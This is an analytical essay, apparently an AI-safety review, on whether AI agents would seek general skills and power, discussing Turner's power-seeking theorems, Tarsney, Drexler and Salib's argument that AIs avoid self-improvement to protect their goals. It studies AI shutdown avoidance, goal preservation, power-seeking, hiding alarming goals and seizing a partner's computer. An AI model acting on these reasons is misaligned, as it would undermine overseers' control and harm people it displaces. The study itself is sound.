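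Sharadin writes about physical resources, but his comparison of alternatives also applies to skills. An agent that needs a permit may have a reason to learn persuasion rather than do nothing, but no reason to learn it rather than hire a lobbyist. If a persuasion score of 0.5 would guarantee the permit, needing the permit gives the agent no reason to aim for 1.0. Sharadin argues that even an open-ended goal doesn't necessarily give an agent a reason to pursue extreme resources over moderate ones, because pursuing extreme resources is harder and can fail in more damaging ways.

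An agent that maximises expected success already compares all its options, so Sharadin's account adds no new obstacle for it. The account does show that "almost every agent has a reason to learn this" is incomplete until someone names the alternative to learning it. Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Learning persuasion might then not promote the goal of building a bridge, since no more of the bridge exists than before. But that seems to be a flaw in the account, because the same reasoning would apply to saving money to buy steel. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with a probabilistic account.

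### What randomly chosen desires would favour

Examples like the milk and the gum show that exceptions exist. To find out how common they are, Gallow asks what we should expect of a rational agent if we know nothing about its desires. He calls each way that things could turn out a world, and represents the agent's desires by a function D that gives each world a number. An act A gives each world *w* a probability P_A(*w*), and the expected utility of the act is

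EU(A) = Σ P_A(*w*) D(*w*).

He then draws the desires at random, on three conditions:

- before the draw, we expect the agent to like every world equally, at some average value μ;
- its liking for a world is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as below it;
- knowing how much it likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow's Proposition 3 is that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, such an agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This follows from pairing each possible set of desires with its mirror image, in which a world that was 5 points above the average is 5 points below it. The two sets are equally likely, and if one favours learning a skill over staying put, the other favours staying put by the same margin. Gallow also lets the agent care about the acts themselves, so it might enjoy studying or hate it.

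One of three acts can be more likely than the others to be the best, even if each act in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. An act that spreads its probability over many worlds has an expected utility close to the average, because the worlds the agent likes and those it dislikes tend to cancel out. An act that leads to one certain world gets that world's full value, so it is more likely to be either the best or the worst of the three.

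Proposition 4 makes this exact for desires drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by ‖P_A‖ = √Σ P_A(*w*)², which is 1 for a certain outcome and falls as the probabilities spread out. The larger this number is, the more likely the agent is to choose the act. In his illustration, the chances of choosing three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Three acts with no worlds in common would produce those figures if they spread their probabilities as follows:

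| The act leads to | ‖P_A‖ | Chance that it is the best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| One certain world | 1.00 | 38% |
| Two equally likely worlds | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely worlds | 0.50 | 29% |

Gallow suspects that cognitive enhancement leaves more to chance than most acts, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it thinks differently. If so, an agent with random desires is a little less likely to choose enhancement than a more predictable act. But he also proves that this effect is limited, since the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given act out of three, and at least a 12.5% chance out of four.

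His suspicion is also more plausible for a redesign of the agent's whole mind than for an ordinary skill. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether the council grants the permit. If the chance that it does is 40%, ‖P_A‖ is 0.72. If learning to argue well would raise that chance to 95%, ‖P_A‖ would rise to 0.95, so the skill would leave less to chance.

### Do later choices bring the pressure back?

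The results above cover single decisions, but a skill usually helps with later decisions. Gallow finds that, over a sequence of decisions, an agent with random desires tends to keep those desires unchanged and to choose acts that lead to more choices later. He imagines a game in which an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, and the plans for getting them leave equal amounts to chance, nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. An agent with random desires would therefore wait on the first day 90% of the time.

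He warns that this bias can lead to strange behaviour. In another game, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. A bias toward more choices is therefore different from a bias toward survival.

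In a comment on the draft, a reader objects that none of Gallow's models includes an act like cognitive enhancement or the other aims on Bostrom's list. The commenter proposes a model with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers. Some actions would change those numbers slightly. Others would improve the agent's predictions, strengthen its later actions or store up resources. The commenter expects that, under most random desires, the agent would build up these abilities and resources early and use them later.

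Gallow replies that he was trying to prove something about every decision, not about one particular model. He sees two opposing biases in the commenter's model. More plans begin by gaining power than begin without it, but those plans may be less predictable. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger. Neither he nor the commenter reports having run the model.

The commenter is right that Proposition 3 alone is not enough to determine whether an agent will learn a skill. It compares acts with fixed consequences, but the consequences of learning persuasion depend on what the agent wants. An agent that wants the bridge will use persuasion to get the permit, and one that hates the bridge will use it to get the permit refused, so both could gain from the same skill.

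In a simple case, we can work out which bias is stronger. Suppose the agent can either apply for the permit now, which is one plan, or learn to argue its case and then choose between a written application and a hearing, which gives it two plans. By Proposition 3, each learning plan has an even chance of beating the immediate application, so the chance that at least one of them does is at least half, however unpredictable learning is. If desires follow a normal distribution and all three plans are equally predictable, the agent will learn two times in three. If each learning plan spreads its probability over four times as many worlds as the immediate application, the agent will still learn about 60% of the time.

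But these odds depend on how many choices the agent has without the skill. If it could start any of five projects today, and all seven plans were equally predictable, it would learn to argue only two times in seven. The bias toward later choices therefore restores part of the case for acquiring skills. It favours a skill that opens up more options than the time spent learning it closes off. If persuasion and dancing open up the same number of options, the bias doesn't favour persuasion, since an agent with random desires may care about either.

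Another commenter questions Gallow's assumption that an agent's liking for one world is unrelated to its liking for another. Many worlds share features, and an agent that wants a bridge should like two worlds with the same bridge about equally, even if a car is blue in one and red in the other. Persuasion is useful to this agent because it makes a whole group of worlds with bridges more likely. If the agent's feelings about those worlds were unrelated, they would mostly cancel out and it would gain little from the skill. Gallow's random agents may therefore have less use for broad skills than agents with recognisable goals.

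Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, has a more basic objection to models of this kind. He argues that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, because the number of possible outcomes explodes as more variables interact, and he concludes that instrumental convergence fails. That conclusion seems too strong, because an agent can notice that it keeps failing to get a permit without rating every possible world. But the objection is a good reason not to treat calculations over all possible worlds as forecasts of what a real agent will do.

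### Counting the options a skill opens

Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to the convergence thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad examines in detail. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, and a discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state *s* as

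Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V*(*s*) is the most the agent can achieve starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The definition subtracts R(*s*) because power concerns the future, and it averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Roughly, a state gives an agent more power if the agent could do well from there under many different goals.

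Their first theorem compares two states. If an agent in the first can do everything that an agent in the second can do, once we relabel the states involved, then the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Here "most" means that if we take any reward function and swap its rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting versions will favour the first state as the second. A second theorem shows that, under some further conditions, moving toward the larger set of options also tends to be the best action. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

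Suppose that an agent that learns to argue reaches a region where it can send a written application or request a hearing, and that without learning it can only send the application. If the region with the skill contains a copy of everything in the other, and the theorem's other conditions hold, learning tends to be at least as good as not learning. This result holds whatever the skill is for, and it supports the claim that skills that widen an agent's options are useful under many goals.

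The theorems leave out much of what makes learning a skill a difficult choice. If the deadline for applications passes while the agent is studying, the states it can reach with the skill no longer include the written application, and the theorem may not apply. The agents in the model also follow the best possible policy for their rewards from the start. The model can represent a new social or physical skill as an extra set of states the agent can reach, but an agent that already makes the best choice can't learn to choose better, so the model excludes much of what Bostrom means by cognitive enhancement.

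Thorstad also doubts that we can predict what an agent will do by counting reward functions. In his example, he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two outcomes produces someone who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. The count gives us a probability only if the way agents acquire their goals makes the original and swapped values similarly likely.

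In another of his examples, designers replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states in which the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the second theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it and stay there. But a sensible agent would see that the states are all much alike. The number of options a skill opens up can likewise be a poor guide to its value, because a skill might open up a thousand trivial options, such as slightly different dance steps.

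### When the goal matters less

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis using weaker assumptions. He represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Tarsney assumes that the agent's goals come from a distribution that favours no outcome, rules out no utility function and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the agent's feelings about different outcomes are unrelated.

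On these assumptions, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because whatever the agent wants, the position offers something better than its previous best option. Cognitive improvement fits this pattern if the agent gives up nothing to get it and it helps the agent learn more from the evidence it has.

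This is close to the result about free skills that Gallow considers uninteresting. Tarsney quotes that complaint from the published version of Gallow's paper and answers that an agent may also give something up for a more powerful position. If the position extends the agent's set of available lotteries in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But Tarsney concedes that in real choices, nearly every option closes off something that another would leave open, so one option's set of lotteries rarely contains another's.

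When neither set contains the other, it may be impossible to say which position a random agent would prefer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the agent's preference without more information about its goals. His proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the rest equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The first is like a skill at preventing disasters, and the second is like a skill at hitting a target. The table gives the agent's expected utility when there are ten outcomes.

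| The agent's goal | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the other nine are worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the other nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Both agents may have good reasons to improve themselves, but the easy-to-please agent should first learn to prevent disasters, while the hard-to-please agent should first learn to hit targets. An observer who knows that an agent is weak in two areas therefore can't always predict which it will work on first without knowing something about its goal.

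Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with such power could get almost exactly what it wants, however hard it is to please. Most agents would find that attractive unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The thesis may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for such control.

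Gaining near-absolute power would probably require many skills, including planning, persuasion and technical ability. An agent with a realistic chance of gaining that power would therefore have a reason to acquire all of them, or at least to control others who had them. It would have this reason under a much wider range of goals than would justify learning any one of those skills alone.

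## The case for specialising, trading and using tools

An agent can get a skill its goal requires from somebody else. The three-skill agent, which scores only 0.2 in persuasion, has a 0.144 chance of completing the bridge if every stage must succeed. Hiring a lobbyist who scores 0.8 raises that chance to 0.576, the same as if the agent raised its own persuasion score to 0.8. Complementary skills make the weak stage worth improving, but the agent can do this without becoming more persuasive itself. Hiring is possible even for an agent whose design forbids it to modify itself.

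### Relying on experts

Bostrom says that an agent with reliable expert advice might even prefer to know less, because knowledge takes effort to acquire and resources to store and process. People often make this choice. Most drivers, for example, never learn to repair a gearbox.

A sea squirt can safely lose brain tissue because the rock it is attached to will stay where it is. An agent that lets its own skills lapse and relies on experts also depends on its surroundings staying the same, but its risk is greater because experts can leave, raise their fees or change sides. It would be sensible to keep a skill in reserve if losing the expert would be disastrous and relearning the skill would be slow.

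The agent must also be able to tell which experts are reliable. One that scores 0.2 in persuasion may be a poor judge of lobbyists, and it has to negotiate with them too. Checking the result is often easier than doing the work. Anyone can see whether the council has granted the permit, for example, though a flaw in the foundations may not show for ten years. An agent that relies on experts still has to choose them, explain what it wants and notice when they fail, so it needs at least some skill in dealing with people.

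### Trading with a weaker partner

An agent can gain from relying on others even if it is better than they are at everything. Suppose it can make 8 units of code or 4 units of design in an hour, while its partner can make 1 of code or 2 of design. The agent gives up 2 units of code for each unit of design it makes, while the partner gives up only half a unit. The partner therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in design, although the agent is twice as fast at it.

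If they trade one for one, the agent gives up 1 unit of code for a design, instead of the 2 units it would give up by making the design itself. The partner gives up one design for a unit of code, instead of two. Both are better off at any exchange rate between 0.5 and 2 units of code per design.

Now suppose each section of the bridge requires one unit of code and one of design. An agent working alone finishes 2.67 sections an hour. If it only writes code and trades some of it one for one for designs from two such partners, it finishes 4. Trade can also make the agent's profile more jagged, because the agent now practises only coding. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) argues that workers usually get more from their time if they concentrate on a narrower range of skills.

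Suppose the agent could learn to make 10 units of design an hour. Each would then cost it only 0.8 units of code.

| How the agent gets its designs | Cost of each in units of code | Sections finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Makes them, without further learning | 2 | 2.67 |
| Buys them at a price of 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Makes them, after learning | 0.8 | 4.44 |

Suppose learning takes 100 hours, during which the agent builds nothing. Without partners, it loses 267 sections and then gains 1.78 an hour, so it makes up the loss in 150 hours. With partners who charge 1, it loses 400 sections and then gains only 0.44 an hour, so making up the loss takes 900 hours. If the partners charge 0.8 or less, learning never saves the agent any work, even though it would then make designs five times as fast as the partners do.

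An agent with a single bridge to build may have less than 900 hours of work ahead of it, in which case it should keep buying designs. For an agent that wants to build as many bridges as possible, forever, the delay would hardly matter. Trade removes that agent's reason to learn only if its partners can keep supplying designs for less than its own designs would cost once it had learned.

The agent might learn to design and still buy its designs, because the partner still gives up only half a unit of code to make each one. The agent would have to make more than 16 designs an hour to give up less than that. The skill could still help the agent bargain. A sole supplier could charge nearly 2 units of code per design to an agent that had not learned to design, but no more than 0.8 to one that had.

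### What flexibility costs inside a system

A broadly capable system may also need more resources to run. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that a system that can adapt to any goal must do without many of the shortcuts that make specialised systems efficient.

He starts with a system made of three separate parts. A world model predicts the consequences of possible plans, a reward function ranks those consequences, and a planner chooses the best plan. A designer could give this system a new goal by replacing only the reward function. But planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, avoid this computation by learning a policy that goes directly from a situation to an action. However, a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another.

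*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes learning a policy as "amortised", because the system does a large computation once and reuses the result in many later decisions. Suppose planning takes 100 units of computation per decision, while a policy takes 10,000 units to learn and 1 unit per decision to use. If an agent makes 5,000 decisions in one domain, planning takes 500,000 units and the policy takes only 15,000. If it makes 50 decisions in each of 100 domains, planning still takes 500,000 units, but learning and using a separate policy for each domain takes just over a million. Learning policies therefore saves computation when an agent's work is repetitive, but planning takes less when the work keeps changing.

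Specialised training can narrow what a system knows as well as what it does. Millidge points out that a system trained entirely on one reward learns only the information relevant to that reward, and can't recover the rest later. A fully flexible system has to keep information that it may never use. He concludes that specialising in a few things can take fairly few resources, while "full generality over everything is prohibitively expensive". We might end up with one fully general system, several general ones, or a very large number of specialised ones, depending, he thinks, on how quickly the resources needed increase with breadth.

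Millidge mainly discusses the ability to switch goals, which differs from having many skills that serve one goal. When he reposted *Orthogonality is expensive* on a forum, readers objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible. He accepted that he needed a better name for the property he meant, and his revised text distinguishes building an AI for any chosen goal from building one that can change goals while it runs. His argument still applies to an agent with a fixed goal if that goal involves very different tasks, such as writing code and obtaining a permit, because a policy for the first will not accomplish the second.

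But a general profile requires much less than "full generality over everything". Millidge appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method beats the others on average across all possible problems. An agent faces only some of those problems, and the ones it faces have a lot in common, so a single method might handle most of them well. One commenter notes that foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and then adapted to particular uses, can pursue almost any goal that is plausible given that data. They are not fully flexible, but they may be flexible enough for most goals a person would give them.

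Evidence from animals is also a doubtful guide to the resources an agent needs to maintain its skills. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to sceptics about AI risk, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human cognition do not limit artificial superintelligence. A sea squirt has to feed its brain even when it isn't using it. Software can keep an unused skill on a disk, which would still take some resources, but probably far fewer.

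### Many services in place of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extends the case for specialising to AI development as a whole. His alternative to a single general agent is a growing collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translating text, designing spacecraft or developing further services. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services, where "comprehensive" means effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The collection could do whatever an AGI could, but no single service would need every skill.

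Drexler bases part of his argument on the structure of knowledge. People can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because each subject depends little on the others. Somebody has to coordinate the specialists who run a chemical plant, but that job uses only a little of what each of them knows. Drexler argues that a single system doing all the work would reproduce the same divisions internally and make them harder to see.

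He also expects developers who care about cost to remove abilities that a task doesn't require. An efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, just as a race car designed for speed will not be able to carry a busload of passengers.

His own example of translation complicates this. He expects translation to improve with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, so the best translator would have a narrow task but very broad knowledge. It might then need little further training to do other work. He also cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks all had the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training. This shows that division of labour can help within a single system, but not that separate specialised agents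 would do better than one agent with specialised parts.

Drexler imagines the range of possible tasks as a floor and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a request falls in a gap, a development service makes a new tile. The first such request is slow and expensive because it requires new training, but later ones can reuse the result. An individual service doesn't need to extend its own abilities because other services fill the gaps, so the collection can become more general while each service stays narrow.

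This explains why people might build and buy specialised systems, but not why an agent with its own goal would stay specialised. If such an agent can always buy good designs cheaply, it may never find it worthwhile to learn to make them. But development services could also make learning easier, since the agent could order an improvement to itself instead of studying for 100 hours. Drexler recognises that people could use the services to build AGI agents, and thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it.

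### When partners are slow, unreliable or hostile

The trading example assumes that each design arrives on time, works, and requires nothing from the agent beyond its price. Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits specialisation more than the size of the market does. Suppose the agent spends effort worth half a unit of code explaining what it wants from each design and fitting the result into its work. The true price is then 1.5 units, and the agent finishes 3.2 sections an hour instead of 4. Learning to design would now break even after about 257 hours instead of 900. For tools, Bostrom says an agent must count the cost of learning to use a new technology and integrating it with what it already has.

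Coordination is hardest when two skills have to be used closely together. At a hearing, the council might offer to approve a lower bridge. The lobbyist doesn't know whether a lower bridge would survive a flood, and the agent doesn't know whether refusing would lose the council's support. The division of labour still works if they can consult before replying, but if the council wants an answer at once, an agent with both skills has an advantage over two specialists, however expert each of them is.

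Mistakes can also cancel the gain from trade. If a third of the designs the agent buys have hidden faults that make a section collapse, its 4 sections an hour become 2.67, the same as if it had made its own designs without learning anything. A careless partner and a dishonest one do the same damage here, though the dishonest one will probably hide the faults better.

Partners may also dislike the agent's goal. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from an exchange if each cares only about what it receives. A lobbyist who thinks the bridge will ruin the town also cares about what the agent does with the permit, and might refuse the job or take the fee and work against it. An agent whose goal others are happy to support can leave gaps in its own skills with little disadvantage. An agent whose goal would alarm them has to do more for itself or hide the goal, which requires social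 skill. Two agents that need the same skills may therefore differ in how much reason they have to learn them.

### Copying and downloading skills

If the agent could download the design skill in six minutes instead of learning it in 100 hours, it would make up the lost work within an hour, even with partners who charged 1. Much of the case for staying jagged depends on learning being slow. If learning is fast, the main remaining drawback is having to store and run the skill. An agent could avoid even that by loading a skill for one job and deleting it afterwards. Its profile would then be jagged at almost every moment, but it could close any gap as soon as it mattered.

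Suppose the partner is a program, and its computer could run a copy of the agent instead. With one partner selling 2 designs an hour at a price of 1, the agent finishes 3.33 sections. Two copies of the agent finish 5.33, even if neither learns anything. Comparative advantage shows that trading with the partner is better for the agent than ignoring it, but not that trading is better than replacing it. If the agent can get control of the computer with little effort, the gains from trade give it no reason to keep the partner running.

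Copies can also specialise. If both learned to make 10 designs an hour, they would finish 8.89 sections together. But they could finish the same number if only one learned and spent most of its time on design while the other wrote code, so training the second copy in design would add nothing. The copies still have a reason to specialise even though they want the same thing and neither would cheat the other. The agent would still have to trust that its goal survived the copying and any later training.

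### Where an agent ends and its tools begin

One of those copies is still poor at design, but the pair can do everything the bridge requires. Whether the result is jagged or general depends on what we count as the agent.

Bostrom suggests that if software agents can exchange bodies, memories and skills, it may sometimes be more useful to identify them by their final values, as "teleological threads". By that standard, the two copies are one agent as long as they share a goal, and that agent has become general by having each copy specialise. A hired lobbyist remains a separate agent because she has goals of her own. A negotiating program with no goals is harder to classify, but it seems natural to treat it as equipment.

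Drexler warns against treating a set of services as a single agent, because doing so leaves out a client's choices, such as consulting a competing provider or asking one provider to criticise another's proposal. There is also no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one, so the set need not pursue any single goal. Yet Drexler also says that a well-integrated set of services amounts to general artificial intelligence. The two claims are compatible because a group, like a city, can have nearly every skill without having a single goal.

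The choice of boundary matters most when someone can take away the outside help. The table compares four ways the three-skill agent might deal with the council.

| Source of persuasion | The agent's own score | Shares the agent's final goal? | Who could withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skill the agent learns or downloads | Rises | Yes, as part of the agent | Anyone who can alter the agent |
| A negotiating program | Stays at 0.2 | No, it has no goal | Anyone who controls its computer |
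| A specialised copy | Stays at 0.2 | Yes, if copying preserved the goal | Anyone who controls its computer |
| A hired lobbyist | Stays at 0.2 | No | The lobbyist |

All four affect whether the council will grant the permit, and an agent's own score can badly understate what it can achieve. Its own score matters much more for judging what it could do after the lobbyist resigned or somebody switched off the program. A tool that the agent controls securely is nearly as good as a skill of its own, but one that its opponents control may be worse than having no tool, because the agent's plans depend on it.

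Part of the dispute over generality therefore depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is a single trained system, the arguments for trade and specialisation imply that many goals give it no reason to fill its own gaps. If its tools and copies are also part of the agent, the same arguments imply that it can gain general capability more easily by relying on them. The two sides would still disagree about whether enough reliable help is available and how often an agent has reason to bring that help under its own control.

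The boundary between a group of specialists and a single general agent is not always sharp. Drexler sees no bright line between safe AI services and unsafe AGI agents. A planner that hires a coder, a designer and a negotiator for one afternoon is clearly working with other agents. If it permanently controls all three and directs everything they do toward its own goal, the group may differ little from a single general agent with four parts.

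## The case that agents will avoid improving themselves

An agent that changes itself to gain a skill risks creating an agent with different goals. Salib, a law professor, argues that this risk would give most AI systems capable of improving themselves good reasons not to. He posted the argument in May 2023 and published a version in May 2024, so his examples date from the time of GPT-4.

The usual argument that advanced AI endangers people combines the orthogonality and convergence theses with the claim that it is hard to align an AI, that is, to get it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Salib points out that this argument doesn't require the makers to be human. An AI that builds a more capable system, or turns itself into one, faces the same danger. He therefore uses the orthogonality thesis, and most of the convergence thesis, to argue against one of the aims on Bostrom's list. When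 he writes that an AI would "fear" improvement, he means only that it would act as if it did.

### Why an improved system might want something else

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger system to collect steel. The steel collector soon starts dismantling the computer its maker runs on. Salib thinks the obvious remedy, giving the new system the same goal as its maker, often fails.

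Suppose the original AI's training rewarded it only for paper clips that it made itself. If it trains a successor with a copy of that reward, the successor will want paper clips made by the successor. Either system can succeed while the other fails, so they compete for steel, and the successor is the better competitor. Exact copies have the same problem if their goals refer to themselves. Two copies of the bridge-building agent can work together if each wants the bridge to exist, but they are rivals if each wants to build it itself. Salib expects self-referential goals to be common, because a system would learn very little if it earned a reward whenever anyone made a paper clip.

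The original AI could avoid this by tying both systems to a single reward function, stored and run in one place, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate successor. Salib replies that a system may learn a goal other than the one its training rewards, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment he cites, a system earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so every key could earn a reward. When the researchers moved the system to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

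An AI rewarded for making paper clips might similarly come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it then trains a successor with the same reward function, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster, and come to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the measure used in training, because it makes more paper clips, but the original AI would see it as a failure that wastes metal.

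Salib gives several reasons to expect this in highly capable systems. Many different goals lead to the same rewarded behaviour, so training reinforces whichever goal a system happens to pursue early on. Concrete aims are also easier to plan around than abstract ones. For example, a person deciding what to do in the morning can reason about breakfast but not about maximising the number of their descendants.

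If an AI's real goal is something it learned, that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret. Being able to read and copy its own reward function might then give the AI little advantage over people here. Salib limits this argument to current methods of machine learning. The argument would not apply to a system like the one Millidge describes, with a separate planner and reward function, because that system could replace its planner without changing its goal.

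### Gans's model of an AI that stays weak

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion earlier about one kind of improvement. In the paper's economic model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. A paper clip AI starts with no strength. If it can buy strength directly, and each addition always brings in more resources than it uses, the AI will keep buying strength until it can take everything.

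Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. A power specialist would soon become stronger than the paper clip AI that switched it on, and would take that AI's resources because it wants power rather than paper clips. The paper clip AI foresees this and leaves it switched off. It will still switch on research specialists, since they have no power to take anything. They won't switch on a power specialist either, because it would take their resources too.

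An agent in this model gets better at production but never at getting resources from others, so its abilities stay uneven in a predictable way. Gans counts both violence and new ways of trading as means of gaining resources. Under that broad definition, the three-skill agent might commission a better coder but avoid commissioning a brilliant negotiator.

Gans argues that telling an AI's power specialist to hand over whatever it gains might not work, because the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power or that its job was over, so it might keep using resources to gain more. He concedes that his result fails if an AI can learn to gain power itself and still keep its original goal. Salib considers Gans's assumptions contestable and does not rely on them. Salib's argument covers an agent that changes itself, so it depends on whether a goal survives learning, which Gans leaves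 open.

### How much risk is worth taking

Even a serious risk to its goal may not be enough to stop an agent, because improvement can also bring large gains. Let S be the value of staying as it is, G the value of a successful change, and L the value of the outcome if the goal is lost, all judged by the agent's present goal. If the chance of losing the goal is *p*, changing is better when

(1 − *p*)G + *p*L > S, which means *p* < (G − S)/(G − L).

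Suppose an agent values staying as it is at 10, a successful change at 30 and losing its goal at 0. It should make the change if the risk of losing its goal is below two thirds. If success is worth only 11, the risk must be below one in eleven. The table gives other cases.

| Case | Staying | Success | Goal lost | Change if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 10 | 30 | 0 | 67% |
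| Small gain | 10 | 11 | 0 | 9% |
| Small gain, but the new goal overlaps with the old one | 10 | 11 | 8 | 33% |
| Small gain, and the successor works against the old goal | 10 | 11 | −20 | 3% |
| Small gain, but staying is dangerous | 2 | 11 | 0 | 82% |
| Enormous gain | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 99.9% |

Salib's argument is therefore weakest for the agents with the strongest reasons to improve themselves. The agent that calculates digits of pi, for example, should accept almost any risk of ending up with a different goal. His argument is much stronger for an agent that is already doing well and has little to gain.

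An agent can also lose its goal through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose each improvement raises the value of success by a tenth and carries a 5% risk to the goal. The agent should accept each one, because 5% is below the break-even risk of one in eleven. After fourteen improvements, the chance that it has kept its goal is only 49%. But the expected value of its position has risen from 10 to about 18.5, so by its original goal it was right to continue, even if it fully understood the danger.

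### The order in which three capabilities arise

Salib thinks an AI's behaviour depends on whether it can improve itself, whether it can recognise the risk from a misaligned successor, and whether it can align that successor with its own goal. These capabilities could arise in any of six orders.

| Order | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it sees the danger, then stops until it can align its successors |
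| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without stopping |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align its successors |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both, then improves |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it is able to |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it is able to |

An AI may avoid improving itself because the improved version might not share its goal. This risk deters an AI only while it can improve itself and recognises the risk but can't yet remove it. An AI that learns to align its successors before it learns to improve itself is therefore never deterred. An AI that improves itself before it can recognise the risk may have lost its original goal by the time it stops, and it will then protect whatever goal it has ended up with.

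Whether an agent acts on the pressure to become more general therefore depends on how good it already is at different things, and getting better at one can stop it from improving at others. Suppose the three-skill agent codes well enough to retrain itself. If it understands little about how training affects goals, it will learn persuasion. If it understands the danger but can't align the result, it may leave its persuasion score at 0.2. Once it learns how to align the result, it can safely continue improving.

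Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems, because he expects them to solve easier problems first. To recognise the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. He argues that deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding and the ability to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment seems harder still, since there appear to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable system with the right goal. He adds that most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the danger, but didn't seem to be very good at machine learning research.

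He therefore predicts that progress will level off temporarily once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say in it. They would understand the risk but not yet know how to avoid it. If they still had serious weaknesses at that point, they would have a reason not to fix them.

The prediction assumes that capability rises along something close to a single scale. Salib acknowledges this assumption and supports it by citing the broad improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But an AI with uneven abilities might be superb at machine learning research and poor at reasoning about its own goals. Evidence from people doesn't rule this out, because human abilities tend to be correlated and an AI's may not be.

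Salib's argument that self-improvement includes everything needed to recognise the risk doesn't depend on a single scale. But a program could try thousands of changes to its own training code and keep those that raised its test scores, without any idea of what it wanted. Salib says such systems would be dangerous, but he doesn't count them as self-improving because they have no reasons of their own. That is fair, since instrumental pressure also requires an agent with reasons. The harder case is an agent that has a reason to learn persuasion, because it knows this would get it a permit, but has no fear of learning it, because it doesn't suspect that doing so could change what it wants.

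Salib also considers what would have to be true for the other orders to be likely. If alignment usually came before improvement, it would have to be easier than people now think, and people would probably solve it soon. If alignment usually came before an AI could recognise the danger, it would have to happen without anyone trying. Salib says the orthogonality thesis would then appear to be false, because AIs would acquire particular goals as they became more capable.

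### Whether AIs could hold back together

An AI that would prefer not to improve itself might do so anyway if it expects its rivals to improve. Suppose staying as it is would be worth 10 if every other AI did the same, but only 2 if a rival improved. Suppose also that improving would be worth 11 if the AI kept its goal and 0 if it lost it, with an even chance of each, for an expected value of 5.5. Each AI should then stay as it is if it expects the others to, and improve if it doesn't. This is a stag hunt. Salib suggests that AI development may have this form, which would make cooperation somewhat easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

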